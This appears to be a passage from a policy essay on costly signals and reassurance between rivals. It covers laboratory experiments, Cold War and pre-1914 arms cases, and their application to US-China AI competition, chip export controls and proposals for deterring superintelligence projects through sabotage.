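They did so much less often than the model predicts, however. Across all levels of trust, their success rate peaked at just over 40 percent, at a weight of 0.6. With trust at two thirds, it peaked at 54 percent. With trust at one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time when the weight was between 0.4 and 1. The model predicts no failures at all at 0.8 and 1. Kydd's claim that reassurance is possible however low trust is to begin with therefore did badly as a description of what people do. (The model does allow that the workable range narrows as trust falls, so some decline in success is what one would expect from players who make mistakes.)

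### Fear of other people's fear

Many benign players were more suspicious than they had reason to be. Yoder and Haynes found that benign players defected 43.4 percent of the time even in conditions where cooperating first would have earned them more on average, given how the other participants actually behaved. With trust at two thirds and a weight of 0.6, the expected payoff was 91 cents for cooperating first and 65 cents for defecting.

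Some of these defectors may just have disliked risk, but defectors also judged their partners less accurately. When a partner cooperated, defectors' trust rose by an average of 0.189, compared with 0.254 for cooperators. Defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, and cooperators did so 79 percent of the time.

Suspicion of this kind can spread to players who didn't have it at first, as fear does in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Suppose two thirds of players are benign, but only 70 percent of the benign ones dare to cooperate in a single round. A player then has a 47 percent chance of meeting someone who cooperates, just under the 50 percent that a benign player needs in order to cooperate.

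The same arithmetic changes how much weight the first step should carry. If a third of players are benign and only 60 percent of those cooperate in the first round, a player has a 20 percent chance of meeting a benign player who cooperates. The model then gives a range of 0.4 to 0.67 for the first step's weight, compared with 0.67 to 2 when every benign player cooperates. This may be why, in preliminary trials with trust at one third, Yoder and Haynes found that reassurance worked best at lower weights than they had expected.

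### From students to presidents

The experiment is good evidence that people can understand this kind of signal. The students had presumably been told little or nothing about the theory, yet the hostile ones stopped faking cooperation as it required a larger sacrifice, and their partners gave more credit to gestures that involved more sacrifice. There is no obvious reason why a president with a staff of analysts would find this harder. Yoder and Haynes argue that experienced leaders would probably follow the model more closely than students do. That would strengthen the finding about the direction of the effect and make the students' low success rates less representative of what leaders would achieve.

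The rates are much harder to apply to real leaders. A student who trusts the wrong person in the main round gets nothing instead of 33 cents, while a leader may lose a war. Those stakes could make leaders calculate the odds more carefully or refuse to gamble at all. Yoder and Haynes cite research in which students and military officers made different choices, though that research used realistic scenarios and their own experiment used an abstract game. They didn't find that players changed their strategy with practice, so inexperience with the game is probably not the main reason for the failures.

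In the laboratory, the students also avoided some difficulties that leaders face. They knew the exact probability that their partner was benign and how much the first round mattered to both of them, and they saw for certain whether their partner had cooperated. Governments have to estimate all of this from intelligence reports and argue about it among themselves. But governments can talk, consult allies and take more than one preliminary step, which the students could not do.

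### How much of the objection survives

In *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), an interviewer offered Mearsheimer the example of Gorbachev, who cut back the Soviet forces best suited to a surprise attack and gradually won the West's trust. Mearsheimer replied that Gorbachev had failed to signal benign intentions, and that the Soviet Union was an "economic and political basket case" that collapsed. He asked exactly how states signal benign intentions, and found the interviewer's explanation too vague. Kydd had published a more precise answer in 2000.

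Mearsheimer's description of the Soviet economy fits that answer. A bankrupt government saves money when it cuts its army, so even a hostile leader gives up less by doing it, and the cut is weaker evidence of good intentions than the same cut by a prosperous country. Rosato goes further and argues that Washington and Moscow mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage even at the end of the Cold War. That is compatible with Kydd's model, in which cooperation starts only after trust passes a threshold. Even the most convincing signals in laboratory experiments left considerable doubt.

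Mearsheimer told the interviewer that proving states can communicate their intentions would "deal my theory a mortal blow". The experiment at most weakens the theory. Cooperation did carry information about a partner's type, and people used it. But Mearsheimer is mainly concerned with future intentions, which he calls "simply unknowable". The computer never changed a player's type between rounds, so the experiment didn't test whether people can predict intentions that might change.

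The result is more damaging to his claim that states' fear comes from their situation. In a 2026 article quoted by India's World, he wrote that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". In the laboratory, benign players facing the same rules and odds made different choices, and more than half cooperated first when it was worth the risk. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a habit of some people and not a rational response to anarchy. They therefore think offensive realism could still be right about the behaviour of many leaders. They considered the first Trump administration an example, because it was confident that China was hostile at a time when experts disagreed.

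If they are right, a gesture's success depends partly on who receives it. A step of the right size may work with one president and fail with the next, even if the weapons and the rival's intentions stay the same.

### Sizing a first step on AI

Suppose the main question between the United States and China is whether both will stop training more capable AI systems for a year. Each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is benign, meaning it would keep to the pause if its rival did. Each can check whether the other has stopped, and the stakes are proportional to the length of the pause. (The last assumption is doubtful if one side is close to a decisive strategic advantage, when a few weeks might matter more than the rest of the year.) They could start with a shorter pause, which should last between 2.4 and 3 months given the model's range of 0.20 to 0.25.

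Eleven weeks would be about the right length for a first pause in training. A country that wanted to win the race would lose more by stopping for that long than it could expect to gain by tricking its rival into a year-long pause, so it would keep training and reveal its intentions. A benign country could accept the risk of the short pause, and if its rival kept training, it would know not to stop for a year.

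One month would be too short, because a country determined to win could spend it preparing data for its next model, get credit for its restraint, and then break the year-long pause. Six months would be too long, because even a benign country would hesitate to fall that far behind a rival it thought was nine times as likely to cheat as to stop.

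## Why showing resolve and giving reassurance conflict

In Kydd's model, a player gains only by looking benign. Governments often also want to look dangerous, at least on some issues. A government shows resolve by telling a rival that it will fight for something, and gives reassurance by telling the rival that it wants little the rival would fight for.

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) divides a state's goals into content, or how much it wants from the other side, and intensity, or how badly it wants each piece. Suppose a state wants 40 square kilometres of sea that its neighbour controls, and values each at $1 billion. If it were sure to win a war that would cost it $30 billion, it would fight, because the prize is worth $40 billion. If it wanted only 20 square kilometres, or valued each of the 40 at $500 million, the prize would be worth $20 billion and it would not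 fight.

The neighbour knows what a war would cost but has to guess the value of the prize. It will hand over the sea only if it believes the prize is worth more than $30 billion, but that same belief would lead it to arm. So states exaggerate their goals when they want concessions and understate them when they want to be left alone.

Yoder gives three conditions for a state to attempt reassurance. Its rival must be unsure of its goals. The state can't be too greedy, because a very greedy state would rather take what it wants now than wait. And the rival must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the state, since otherwise the state has little to fear from the rival's distrust and does better to look tough.

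The United States and China probably meet all three conditions on AI. Neither is sure of the other's goals, and Washington can withhold chips. But a government that thought its rival could no longer slow it down would have less reason to offer reassurance. On other issues, Yoder thinks China has already moved from reassurance to bargaining. It used to play down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea, under the maxim "hide capabilities and bide time", and now it advertises its willingness to fight for them. A Chinese official may therefore want to seem unthreatening on AI while still showing resolve over Taiwan, where the chips are made.

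### Why it is easier to look tough than harmless

Yoder thinks reassurance is possible but generally harder than showing resolve, partly because rising states have a motive to hide their aims. In the early 2000s, China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions. A hostile China would have done the same, because cooperation kept its economy growing and avoided containment, so Americans could learn little about China's aims from it. Rivals have more reason to believe a rising state's threats, because a state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing once it is stronger.

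With AI, it isn't obvious which state is rising. China has gained on the United States economically for decades, but American companies have far more computing power, and if AI speeds up AI research, the leader may extend its lead. Each government can suspect that the other will behave well only for as long as it has to. China gives up little by calling for international rules while it is behind, since rules that slow everyone down favour whoever is catching up. American promises are hard to believe because they might not bind the United States if it won a decisive strategic advantage.

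Honest reassurance also tends to require a bigger sacrifice than honest resolve. A leader who publicly vows to defend an island will look weak if they back down. Political scientists call this tying hands, and a leader who really will fight loses nothing by making the vow. They call it sinking costs when a state pays up front, for example by building a fortress on the island, but a state that means to fight can at least use the fortress.

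A state that cuts its army to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against every other country. Leaders also cannot easily commit themselves by promising restraint, because voters seldom punish them for being too tough on an adversary. Allies might punish a broken promise, but only if they dislike the new policy and could manage without the state that broke it.

AI probably widens this gap. A new data centre shows that a country is determined to stay ahead, and also earns money. A pause in training shows restraint, but loses money and lets third countries catch up. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would reassure them, but also show them what to attack.

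Some kinds of cooperation on AI would require a benign government to give up very little. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail, because it would help whoever builds superintelligence first to keep control of it. But a government that hoped to dominate the world with superintelligence would want to control it too. Joining such research is therefore better evidence that a government fears the technology than that it is peaceful.

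Yoder's remaining reason is that a rival often can't tell which issue an action is about. China's push into the South China Sea could be about natural resources, national identity, military power or control of shipping. The United States cares much more about the last two, so China has reason to talk about identity whatever its real motive. Nazi Germany similarly presented its aggression in the 1930s as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. In bargaining, states have more reason to be frank about their priorities. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

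AI has so many uses that this ambiguity is hard to avoid. When China spends heavily on making its own chips, it may be seeking economic growth, independence from American suppliers, a stronger army or superintelligence. Washington should worry a great deal about superintelligence but need not worry much about growth.

The ambiguity can also make a peaceful state look hostile. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to Americans than to the British. Once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries found that they agreed on most other issues. Yoder thinks something similar could happen with China if its ambitions turn out to be mainly regional.

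### When a rival doesn't know what to fake

Yoder's obstacles matter most when everyone knows what cooperation looks like. A government that wants to seem cooperative about arms knows it should cut them. Haynes and Yoder, in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, argue that on many other issues cooperation is subjective, because it depends on what the other side wants. A state that doesn't know what its rival wants can't tell which acts would seem cooperative, so it has little reason to pretend and pursues its own goals. Each side then quickly learns what the other is like.

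Chinese companies' practice of publishing their models for anyone to download might reveal something about Beijing's intentions. Some Americans could welcome this as openness, and others could see it as a bid for influence or a security risk. If Beijing can't predict the reaction in Washington, its policy on publishing models probably reflects what it wants. A pause in training would be weaker evidence of its intentions, because everyone knows a pause would look cooperative.

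This suggests that a government trying to learn a rival's aims should sometimes avoid announcing what behaviour it wants to see. But honest behaviour helps to reassure only if the two states' goals are compatible. Haynes and Yoder illustrate their model with the split between China and the Soviet Union, where honest behaviour revealed a conflict.

### Chip controls as a hedge

Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, argues that a declining state can make a rising state's cooperation more believable by adopting limited containment, short of war, before it knows what the rising state wants.

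An example with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose a hostile rising state can grab something worth 3 now, but will then face full containment and gain only 2 more later, for a total of 5. It does better to pretend to be friendly, grow undisturbed and take 10 later. Now suppose the declining state contains it a little however it behaves, which cuts the reward for pretending from 10 to 4. The hostile state then does better to grab now and reveal itself. A benign state doesn't want to grab anything, so it still cooperates, and the declining state can tell which kind it faces. In Yoder's model this is enough to avert a preventive war even during a large shift in power, though two states with compatible goals still have to put up with some competition.

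American controls on advanced chips could work this way. If they slow China without crippling it, a China that wanted to dominate the United States would gain less by biding its time. Chinese cooperation on AI would then be better evidence of good intentions than if China could buy every chip it wanted.

But this works only if the controls stay in place when China cooperates. If Washington offered to lift them in return for good behaviour, the reward for pretending would go back up to 10. Yet Washington can't use the controls to change Chinese policy without making that offer. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, observes that sanctions are often ambiguous, because the target can't tell whether the sender means to lift them or simply wants to do damage. A government therefore has to choose between controls that help it learn China's intentions and controls that it can trade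 away.

Chinese officials may also conclude from the controls that the United States is hostile. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on the AI Prospects site, warns that what one side considers "reasonable hedging" looks to others like aggression. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States is benign, and that a benign United States would impose controls half the time and a hostile one 90 percent of the time. In 100 such cases, 30 benign and 36 hostile governments would impose controls. Once Beijing sees controls, it should therefore put the chance that the United States is benign at 30 in 66, or about 45 percent. In the stag hunt, that is low enough to make a benign China arm.

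China might then build its own chip industry purely to protect itself, and Washington could take this as proof that China was racing. Haynes's *A Question of Costliness* also finds conditions under which hedging makes it harder for a benign state to signal its intentions.

Beijing's choice between the two readings of chip controls depends on what it expects from a benign America. If Beijing believed that any cautious government would restrict the chips, it would learn nothing from the controls and its trust would stay at 60 percent. Washington can encourage this belief by keeping the controls limited and steady and by describing them as a precaution. That description is much harder to believe when officials present the controls as a way to beat China. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced. The loosening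 should have calmed Beijing somewhat, though less if Chinese officials attributed it to Nvidia's wish to sell chips.

### Why a threat needs a promise

A state that makes a threat also has to reassure its target. Schelling pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" implies "and if you stop, I won't". If the target expects to be shot either way, it has no reason to stop.

Suppose a state would lose 4 points by obeying a demand and 10 by being punished. It thinks it has a 70 percent chance of being punished if it defies the demand and a 20 percent chance if it obeys. Its expected loss is 7 if it defies and 6 if it obeys (4 for obeying, plus a 20 percent chance of losing 10), so it obeys. Now the threatening state moves more forces to the border. The target raises its estimates to 90 percent if it defies and 60 percent if it obeys, because the forces look ready to attack whatever it does. Its expected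 loss is now 9 if it defies and 10 if it obeys, so it defies the demand even though it finds the threat more believable than before.

Pauly makes the same point about power in general, arguing that the stronger a state is, the more others believe its threats and the less they believe its promises to hold back. North Korea cites Libya as a reason not to disarm. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear weapons programme, but Western countries intervened there in 2011, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, died in the uprising. Iran nevertheless signed a nuclear deal a few years later. An American offer in 2013 to let it keep some uranium enrichment had helped, perhaps because it showed that Washington wanted a deal more than a war. After the first Trump administration abandoned the agreement and reimposed sanctions, Iran refused a new one because it expected the Americans to break that too.

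### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed applying deterrence to AI. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked likely to produce a superintelligence. A state might start by secretly spoiling a model's training, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja say that states have a strong incentive to sabotage such projects anyway, and that clear warnings and inspections would make this less dangerous. Their main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own.

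This threat comes with a promise that a country can keep its data centres if it stays behind the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that it would use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Under MAIM, rivals need to believe a smaller promise, which is easier to check. A country whose data centres have run undisturbed for two years has some evidence that its rival keeps its word.

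But that rival must also be able to see that the country is complying. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could mistake ordinary activity for a threat and carry out needless sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence, explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why this is likely. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so a company can approach the red line while building a commercial product. It can also cross the line in steps too small to justify an attack. In the example above, such mistakes make a country that obeys more likely to be punished, which weakens its reason to obey.

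The threat may also be too weak. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. If the target lost 3 from sabotage instead of 10, it would rather be sabotaged than comply and lose 4. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country that stops its AI programme loses about as much as one whose rival wrecks it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can concentrate on the most dangerous methods. A country that gave up only intelligence recursion would keep most of its AI industry, so it would lose much less by complying than Rehman and colleagues assume.

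The two camps also disagree about what it means when a country protects its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival would confirm its "belligerent intentions" by hardening its project and refusing to negotiate after warnings. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own AI systems, because a country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also prefer resilience to an all-out race. A Chinese engineer who moved a data centre underground might be following this advice, but an American reader of Hendrycks and Khoja might see the move as preparation for a bid to rule the world.

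Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is a formal pledge by both countries not to attack each other's AI progress. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but thinks a pledge would give them a starting point. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces a sudden defeat. If he is wrong, each side will doubt the pledge most when it fears such a defeat.

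Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), fear of sabotage could slow both countries. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM seems worth considering only together with inspections good enough to show who is complying, because without them it gives a frightened country a reason to hide its work and hurry.

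### How talk of winning sounds abroad

When American politicians talk about winning the AI race, they are mostly addressing Americans. Suppose a president wants only to be safe from Chinese AI and would stop racing if China did. Voters dislike weakness, so the president promises to win. A Chinese official who reads the speech knows that a hostile president, or almost anyone running for office, would have made the same promise. If nothing else were involved, the official would learn very little from the speech.

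But the promise also makes it harder for the president to hold back. In the stag hunt, a benign player gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from arming against an unarmed rival. If voters would now punish restraint enough to lower its payoff by 1.5, mutual restraint is worth only 0.5, less than arming. The president is as peaceful as before but now has the payoffs of a hostile type. A Chinese official who understands American elections therefore has more reason to worry than one who does not.

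The official also has to guess whether winning includes being able to dictate to China, and the president gains no votes by ruling that out. If the official assumes it does, China speeds up its AI development. Americans then see China racing, and the next candidate promises to win by a larger margin. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold.

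American boasts about winning the AI race can be dangerous even if Beijing thinks the United States is peaceful. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that a state that believes it is losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. This danger grows as American claims to be winning become more convincing.

Displays of strength meant for allies can cause similar trouble. The United States and South Korea can reassure South Koreans by showing that they could strike deep inside the North. But Pauly warns officials in Washington and Seoul not to assume that Pyongyang believes they won't strike first. If North Korea's leaders fear for their lives, they have a reason to attack early, or to let officers launch nuclear weapons without waiting for orders. The display may also fail to reassure the ally. Pauly cites research in which operations that South Koreans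 found too provocative increased their support for building their own nuclear weapons.

A government can reduce the conflict between resolve and reassurance by demanding only a small thing that it values highly. In the example of the disputed sea, a state that wants only 2 square kilometres, but values each at $20 billion, has $40 billion at stake and will fight, yet its neighbour can satisfy it by giving up very little. Pauly argues that calls for the United States to make China's democratisation, a much larger goal, its ultimate objective leave less room to bargain and undermine American assurances over Taiwan.

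An American president could apply this to AI by saying that the United States will not let any country gain the power to disarm it, and that it doesn't seek that power over China. This would show as much resolve as a promise to win, but ask China to give up much less. Beijing would want evidence that the president meant it, and some voters would ask why the United States was not trying to win.

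## What past arms races and survey experiments show

A state that scraps tanks to reassure its neighbour is less able to defend itself if the neighbour attacks. In Kydd's model, a benign state can still find a first step that is small enough to risk but large enough to help reassure its neighbour. Montgomery doubted that states can often do this with real weapons. He argued that a state can reveal its motives through its arms without endangering itself only if offensive weapons differ from defensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

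Jervis had already explained why the first condition matters. The second is more surprising, because a defensive advantage seems to help peaceful states. Suppose a country faces a neighbour with $10 billion of tanks, and can buy either forts or tanks of its own.

| Cost of forts that would stop the neighbour | A peaceful country buys | An expansionist country buys |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion (defence has the advantage) | Forts | Forts, because an attack would fail |
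| $10 billion (neither has the advantage) | Forts | Tanks |
| $30 billion (attack has the advantage) | Tanks, because it can't afford the forts | Tanks |

The country's purchases reveal what it wants only when the forts cost $10 billion. At $3 billion everyone builds forts, so a peaceful country could show that it is peaceful only by cutting so deeply that its forts no longer protected it. At $30 billion it would have to give up the tanks it relies on to show this.

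But a country that can protect itself for $3 billion hardly needs reassurance, since it is fairly safe whatever its neighbour wants. Montgomery's conditions are therefore a better guide to when states can learn each other's motives than to when they can avoid an arms race. He illustrated them with the naval race between Britain and Germany, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies.

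### Battleships before 1914

With its Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900, Germany set out to build a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, the fleet was meant both to give Germany a real chance in a defensive war and to coerce Britain into treating Germany as an equal. Such coercion was common before the First World War, when, according to Military Strategy Magazine, governments tried to intimidate their rivals with mobilisations, exercises near the border and bigger arms programmes. By Tang's standard, a fleet built partly for coercion is partly malign, so British reassurance had poor prospects.

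Both sides also feared attack. German officers worried that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet in harbour before it was finished, much as it had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Admiral Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, did suggest such an attack to the king. British readers bought thrillers about a surprise German invasion. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) describes each side suspecting the other's motives and measuring its own efforts against the other's, though some historians now dispute this account.

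Britain offered some restraint. A new Liberal government cut the number of large warships it planned to start each year from four to three, and in 1908 to two. The prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, also wanted to discuss limits on arms at the Hague peace conference of 1907. Britain gave up little with these offers, because it was well ahead. German leaders saw the proposal as an attempt to freeze that lead and refused to discuss it. In 1908 Germany raised its own rate of building to four large ships a year, and in 1909 Britain ordered eight.

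The case fits Montgomery's argument well. Neither navy could give up its means of attack and keep its defences, because it used the same battleships for both. A cut deep enough to reassure Germany might have exposed Britain, which imported much of its food, to starvation. A hostile Britain could also have made any cut that was safe, so such a cut would have been little evidence of good intentions.

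In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin for talks. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, but Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack. During the visit, Winston Churchill said in a speech that a navy was a necessity for Britain but more of a luxury for Germany. He was explaining why Britain could not let its navy fall behind, but many Germans took it as an insult.

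The race slowed soon afterwards because Germany was losing and needed the money for its army, as it feared Russia and France. It did not slow because either side had reassured the other. In early 1913, the year before Britain and Germany went to war, Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral behind the German fleet, said he could accept ten battleships to Britain's sixteen, slightly less than the two thirds he had wanted.

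### Khrushchev's soldiers

Khrushchev made much larger offers and asked for nothing in return. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) used American archives to find out what officials in Washington thought of these offers.

| Announced | Size of the cut | What American officials made of it |
|---|---|---|
| August 1955 | 640,000 | They were unsure it was real, because Moscow kept the size of its forces secret |
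| May 1956 | 1.2 million | They put it down to economic weakness, propaganda and preparation for nuclear war |
| January 1958 | 300,000 | They credited new weapons and the need to save money, and suspected Moscow of counting old cuts again |
| January 1960 | 1.2 million, including 250,000 officers | They accepted that Khrushchev was replacing soldiers with missiles |

The American reaction to the Soviet troop cut of 1956 is the most revealing. American military leaders believed that only nuclear weapons kept the Soviet army from overrunning Europe, and officials thought Moscow was unlikely to reduce that army because it was the greatest Soviet advantage. An unforced cut should therefore have impressed them. Instead, President Eisenhower said the Soviets were only imitating what the United States had already done. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought they needed workers for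 farms and factories, and pointed out that trained men could quickly return to the ranks, turning an army of two and a half million into one of ten million.

Some of this was sensible. Khrushchev did want to move money and labour into the civilian economy, although Bowen argues that the economy did not force him to cut. He also wanted to weaken NATO. In March 1956 he told the Danish prime minister that the Soviet Union would reduce its forces to prove its peacefulness, and that "it will be hard for you to maintain NATO". Dulles suspected that the cut was aimed at West German rearmament, and he was probably close to right. Even a hostile government has a reason to make a cut if it weakens a rival's alliance.

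Secrecy also reduced the credit Khrushchev received. He later said the Soviet Union had 5.7 million troops in 1955, but declassified documents put the authorised number at 4.8 million. American officials who didn't know the starting number could hardly tell how much Moscow was giving up. Premier Nikolai Bulganin did send Eisenhower details of the cut, and Marshal Zhukov told the visiting head of the US Air Force that it was meant to remove fear. Eisenhower doubted that it would. In late 1956 the Soviet Union made nuclear threats over Suez and invaded Hungary, which made the reassurance less convincing.

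The 1960 cut was harder to dismiss. It would have left the Soviet Union with about 2.4 million troops, fewer than the 2.5 million that an American study had just proposed as the minimum for the United States. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, largely accepted the figures and concluded that Moscow seemed to have ruled out general war as a deliberate policy. Bowen thinks Washington read this signal correctly because Khrushchev was visibly risking his position by angering the army.

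But even this reading changed little. American officials hardly discussed a gesture in return and soon went back to worrying about missiles. In April the secretary of defence, Thomas Gates, saw "no fundamental change in the threat" to Berlin. The Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May, and a planned summit collapsed. In July 1961, during a new crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev suspended the cuts, and both countries went on building missiles.

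Bowen's emphasis on political risk explains why Washington believed the cut was real, but not why it would show that Khrushchev was peaceful. A leader might anger his generals because he wants peace, or because he thinks missiles will frighten his enemies more cheaply than soldiers. Nuclear weapons made it easier for Khrushchev to do without a huge army, which also made giving one up weaker evidence of his intentions. (He had only four operational intercontinental missiles at the time, but he expected more.)

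### Gorbachev's tanks

Gorbachev faced the same suspicion. *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, March 1988) observed that earlier Soviet leaders had also promised not to frighten anyone, and that crises in Hungary, Berlin and Cuba had followed. Snyder (1988) doubted that Soviet civilian leaders cared as much about carrying out a defensive doctrine as about announcing one.

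In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-20s aimed at Western Europe. Critics replied that the treaty left the Soviet advantage in soldiers and tanks untouched. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut 500,000 troops without waiting for an agreement, and would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Bowen notes that this was 20 percent more than the West had ever asked for in its long negotiations over troops in Europe.

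These cuts came closer to meeting Montgomery's conditions than Khrushchev's had. The Soviet Union would have needed tank divisions near the border to invade West Germany, but it could protect its own territory without many of them. It also kept its nuclear weapons, so it could give up these divisions without inviting an invasion.

American officials had thought the Soviet military would prevent such a cut, and they accepted it as a sincere signal. But they worried that Gorbachev had risked too much and hardliners would overthrow him and reverse his policies. President Bush started to change his view of Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. By then Gorbachev had let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe without sending in troops, which was a far greater sacrifice than six tank divisions. In 1990 the two alliances agreed to equal limits on tanks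 and other heavy weapons in Europe, and in 1991 the superpowers agreed to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons.

The political scientist William Wohlforth, whom Bowen quotes, was struck by how many gestures it took to reassure the Americans. A calculation shows why it might take several. Suppose Washington initially sees a 10 percent chance that the rival government is benign, and a benign government is twice as likely as a hostile one to make each concession. That estimate rises to 18 percent after one concession, 31 percent after two, 47 percent after three and 64 percent after four. It rises this much only if each concession adds new evidence. If officials think a shortage of money explains all four, they learn very little from the later ones.

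### Osgood's plan

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a state to build trust with a rival through a series of small steps. He called it GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". The state announces a concession, explains that it is part of a deliberate effort to reduce tension, and carries it out on schedule. It invites the rival to do something in return but doesn't insist on a particular response. Each step should be easy to verify and should leave the state able to defend itself. If the rival responds well, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists firmly and later tries again.

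At first, the announcements are only weak evidence of a government's intentions, but its rival can check whether it follows through. If the government keeps five promises on time, that is some evidence that it will keep the sixth.

President Kennedy seemed to try something similar in 1963. In a speech at American University on 10 June, he urged Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and in October Kennedy approved the sale of wheat to the Soviet Union. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this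 "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it supported the theory that gestures could reduce tension.

Kennedy gave up little with his promise, because the United States had completed a large series of tests the year before. Negotiations for a test ban had begun in 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both leaders a strong reason to try harder. They may also have shared an interest that had little to do with trust. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A test ban helped by putting pressure on other countries not to develop bombs.

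The thaw also did little to slow the arms race. Testing continued underground, and the Soviet force of intercontinental missiles grew from roughly a hundred in 1963 to about 1,500 in 1972. Osgood's plan has a reasonable claim to success in its main aim of reducing tension, but two governments that get along better may still keep building weapons.

Gorbachev's policy had much larger results but followed Osgood's plan less closely. In August 1985 he stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the pause several times, until early 1987, while the Americans went on testing. In Osgood's plan, the rival's responses justify taking larger risks, but Gorbachev took them without getting much in return. His own beliefs and the state of the Soviet economy explain this better than GRIT does, though supporters of GRIT can argue that his persistence eventually worked.

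### Giving up germ weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stockpile, whatever the Soviet Union did. An international treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat.

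Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons was real, but the United States gave up little by making it. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and officials doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle. Even an aggressive American government might have made the same choice, perhaps also hoping to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

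Some Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had expected to find a secret American programme until he toured sites in the United States in December 1991 and saw none. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and historian of the Cold War, double agents fed the Soviets false reports that the programme had continued.

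Other officials may have seen a chance to get ahead while the Americans stood still. The two motives are hard to separate, and an individual official could have had both. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Inspections might have calmed the officials who were afraid and made cheating riskier for the others, neither of which Nixon's announcement could do alone.

### Who believes an assurance?

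In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory game, students gave a stranger more credit for a costlier gesture, but they had no history with that stranger. Dulles, by contrast, had spent years forming a view of the Soviet Union. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun, examines how such views affect people's responses to signals. It reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which required Iran to give up most of its enriched uranium and accept inspections. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of the people who needed reassurance least, so the signals widened the differences in opinion.

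As a made-up example, a dove's trust in Iran might rise from 60 to 75 percent while a hawk's rises only from 20 to 22. Both trust Iran more than before, but the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 53. This can be rational. A hawk who thinks a hostile Iran would sign a deal and then cheat should learn less from the signature than a dove who thinks a hostile Iran would refuse to sign. It still makes a rival harder to reassure, because the rival's hawks are usually the ones who need convincing.

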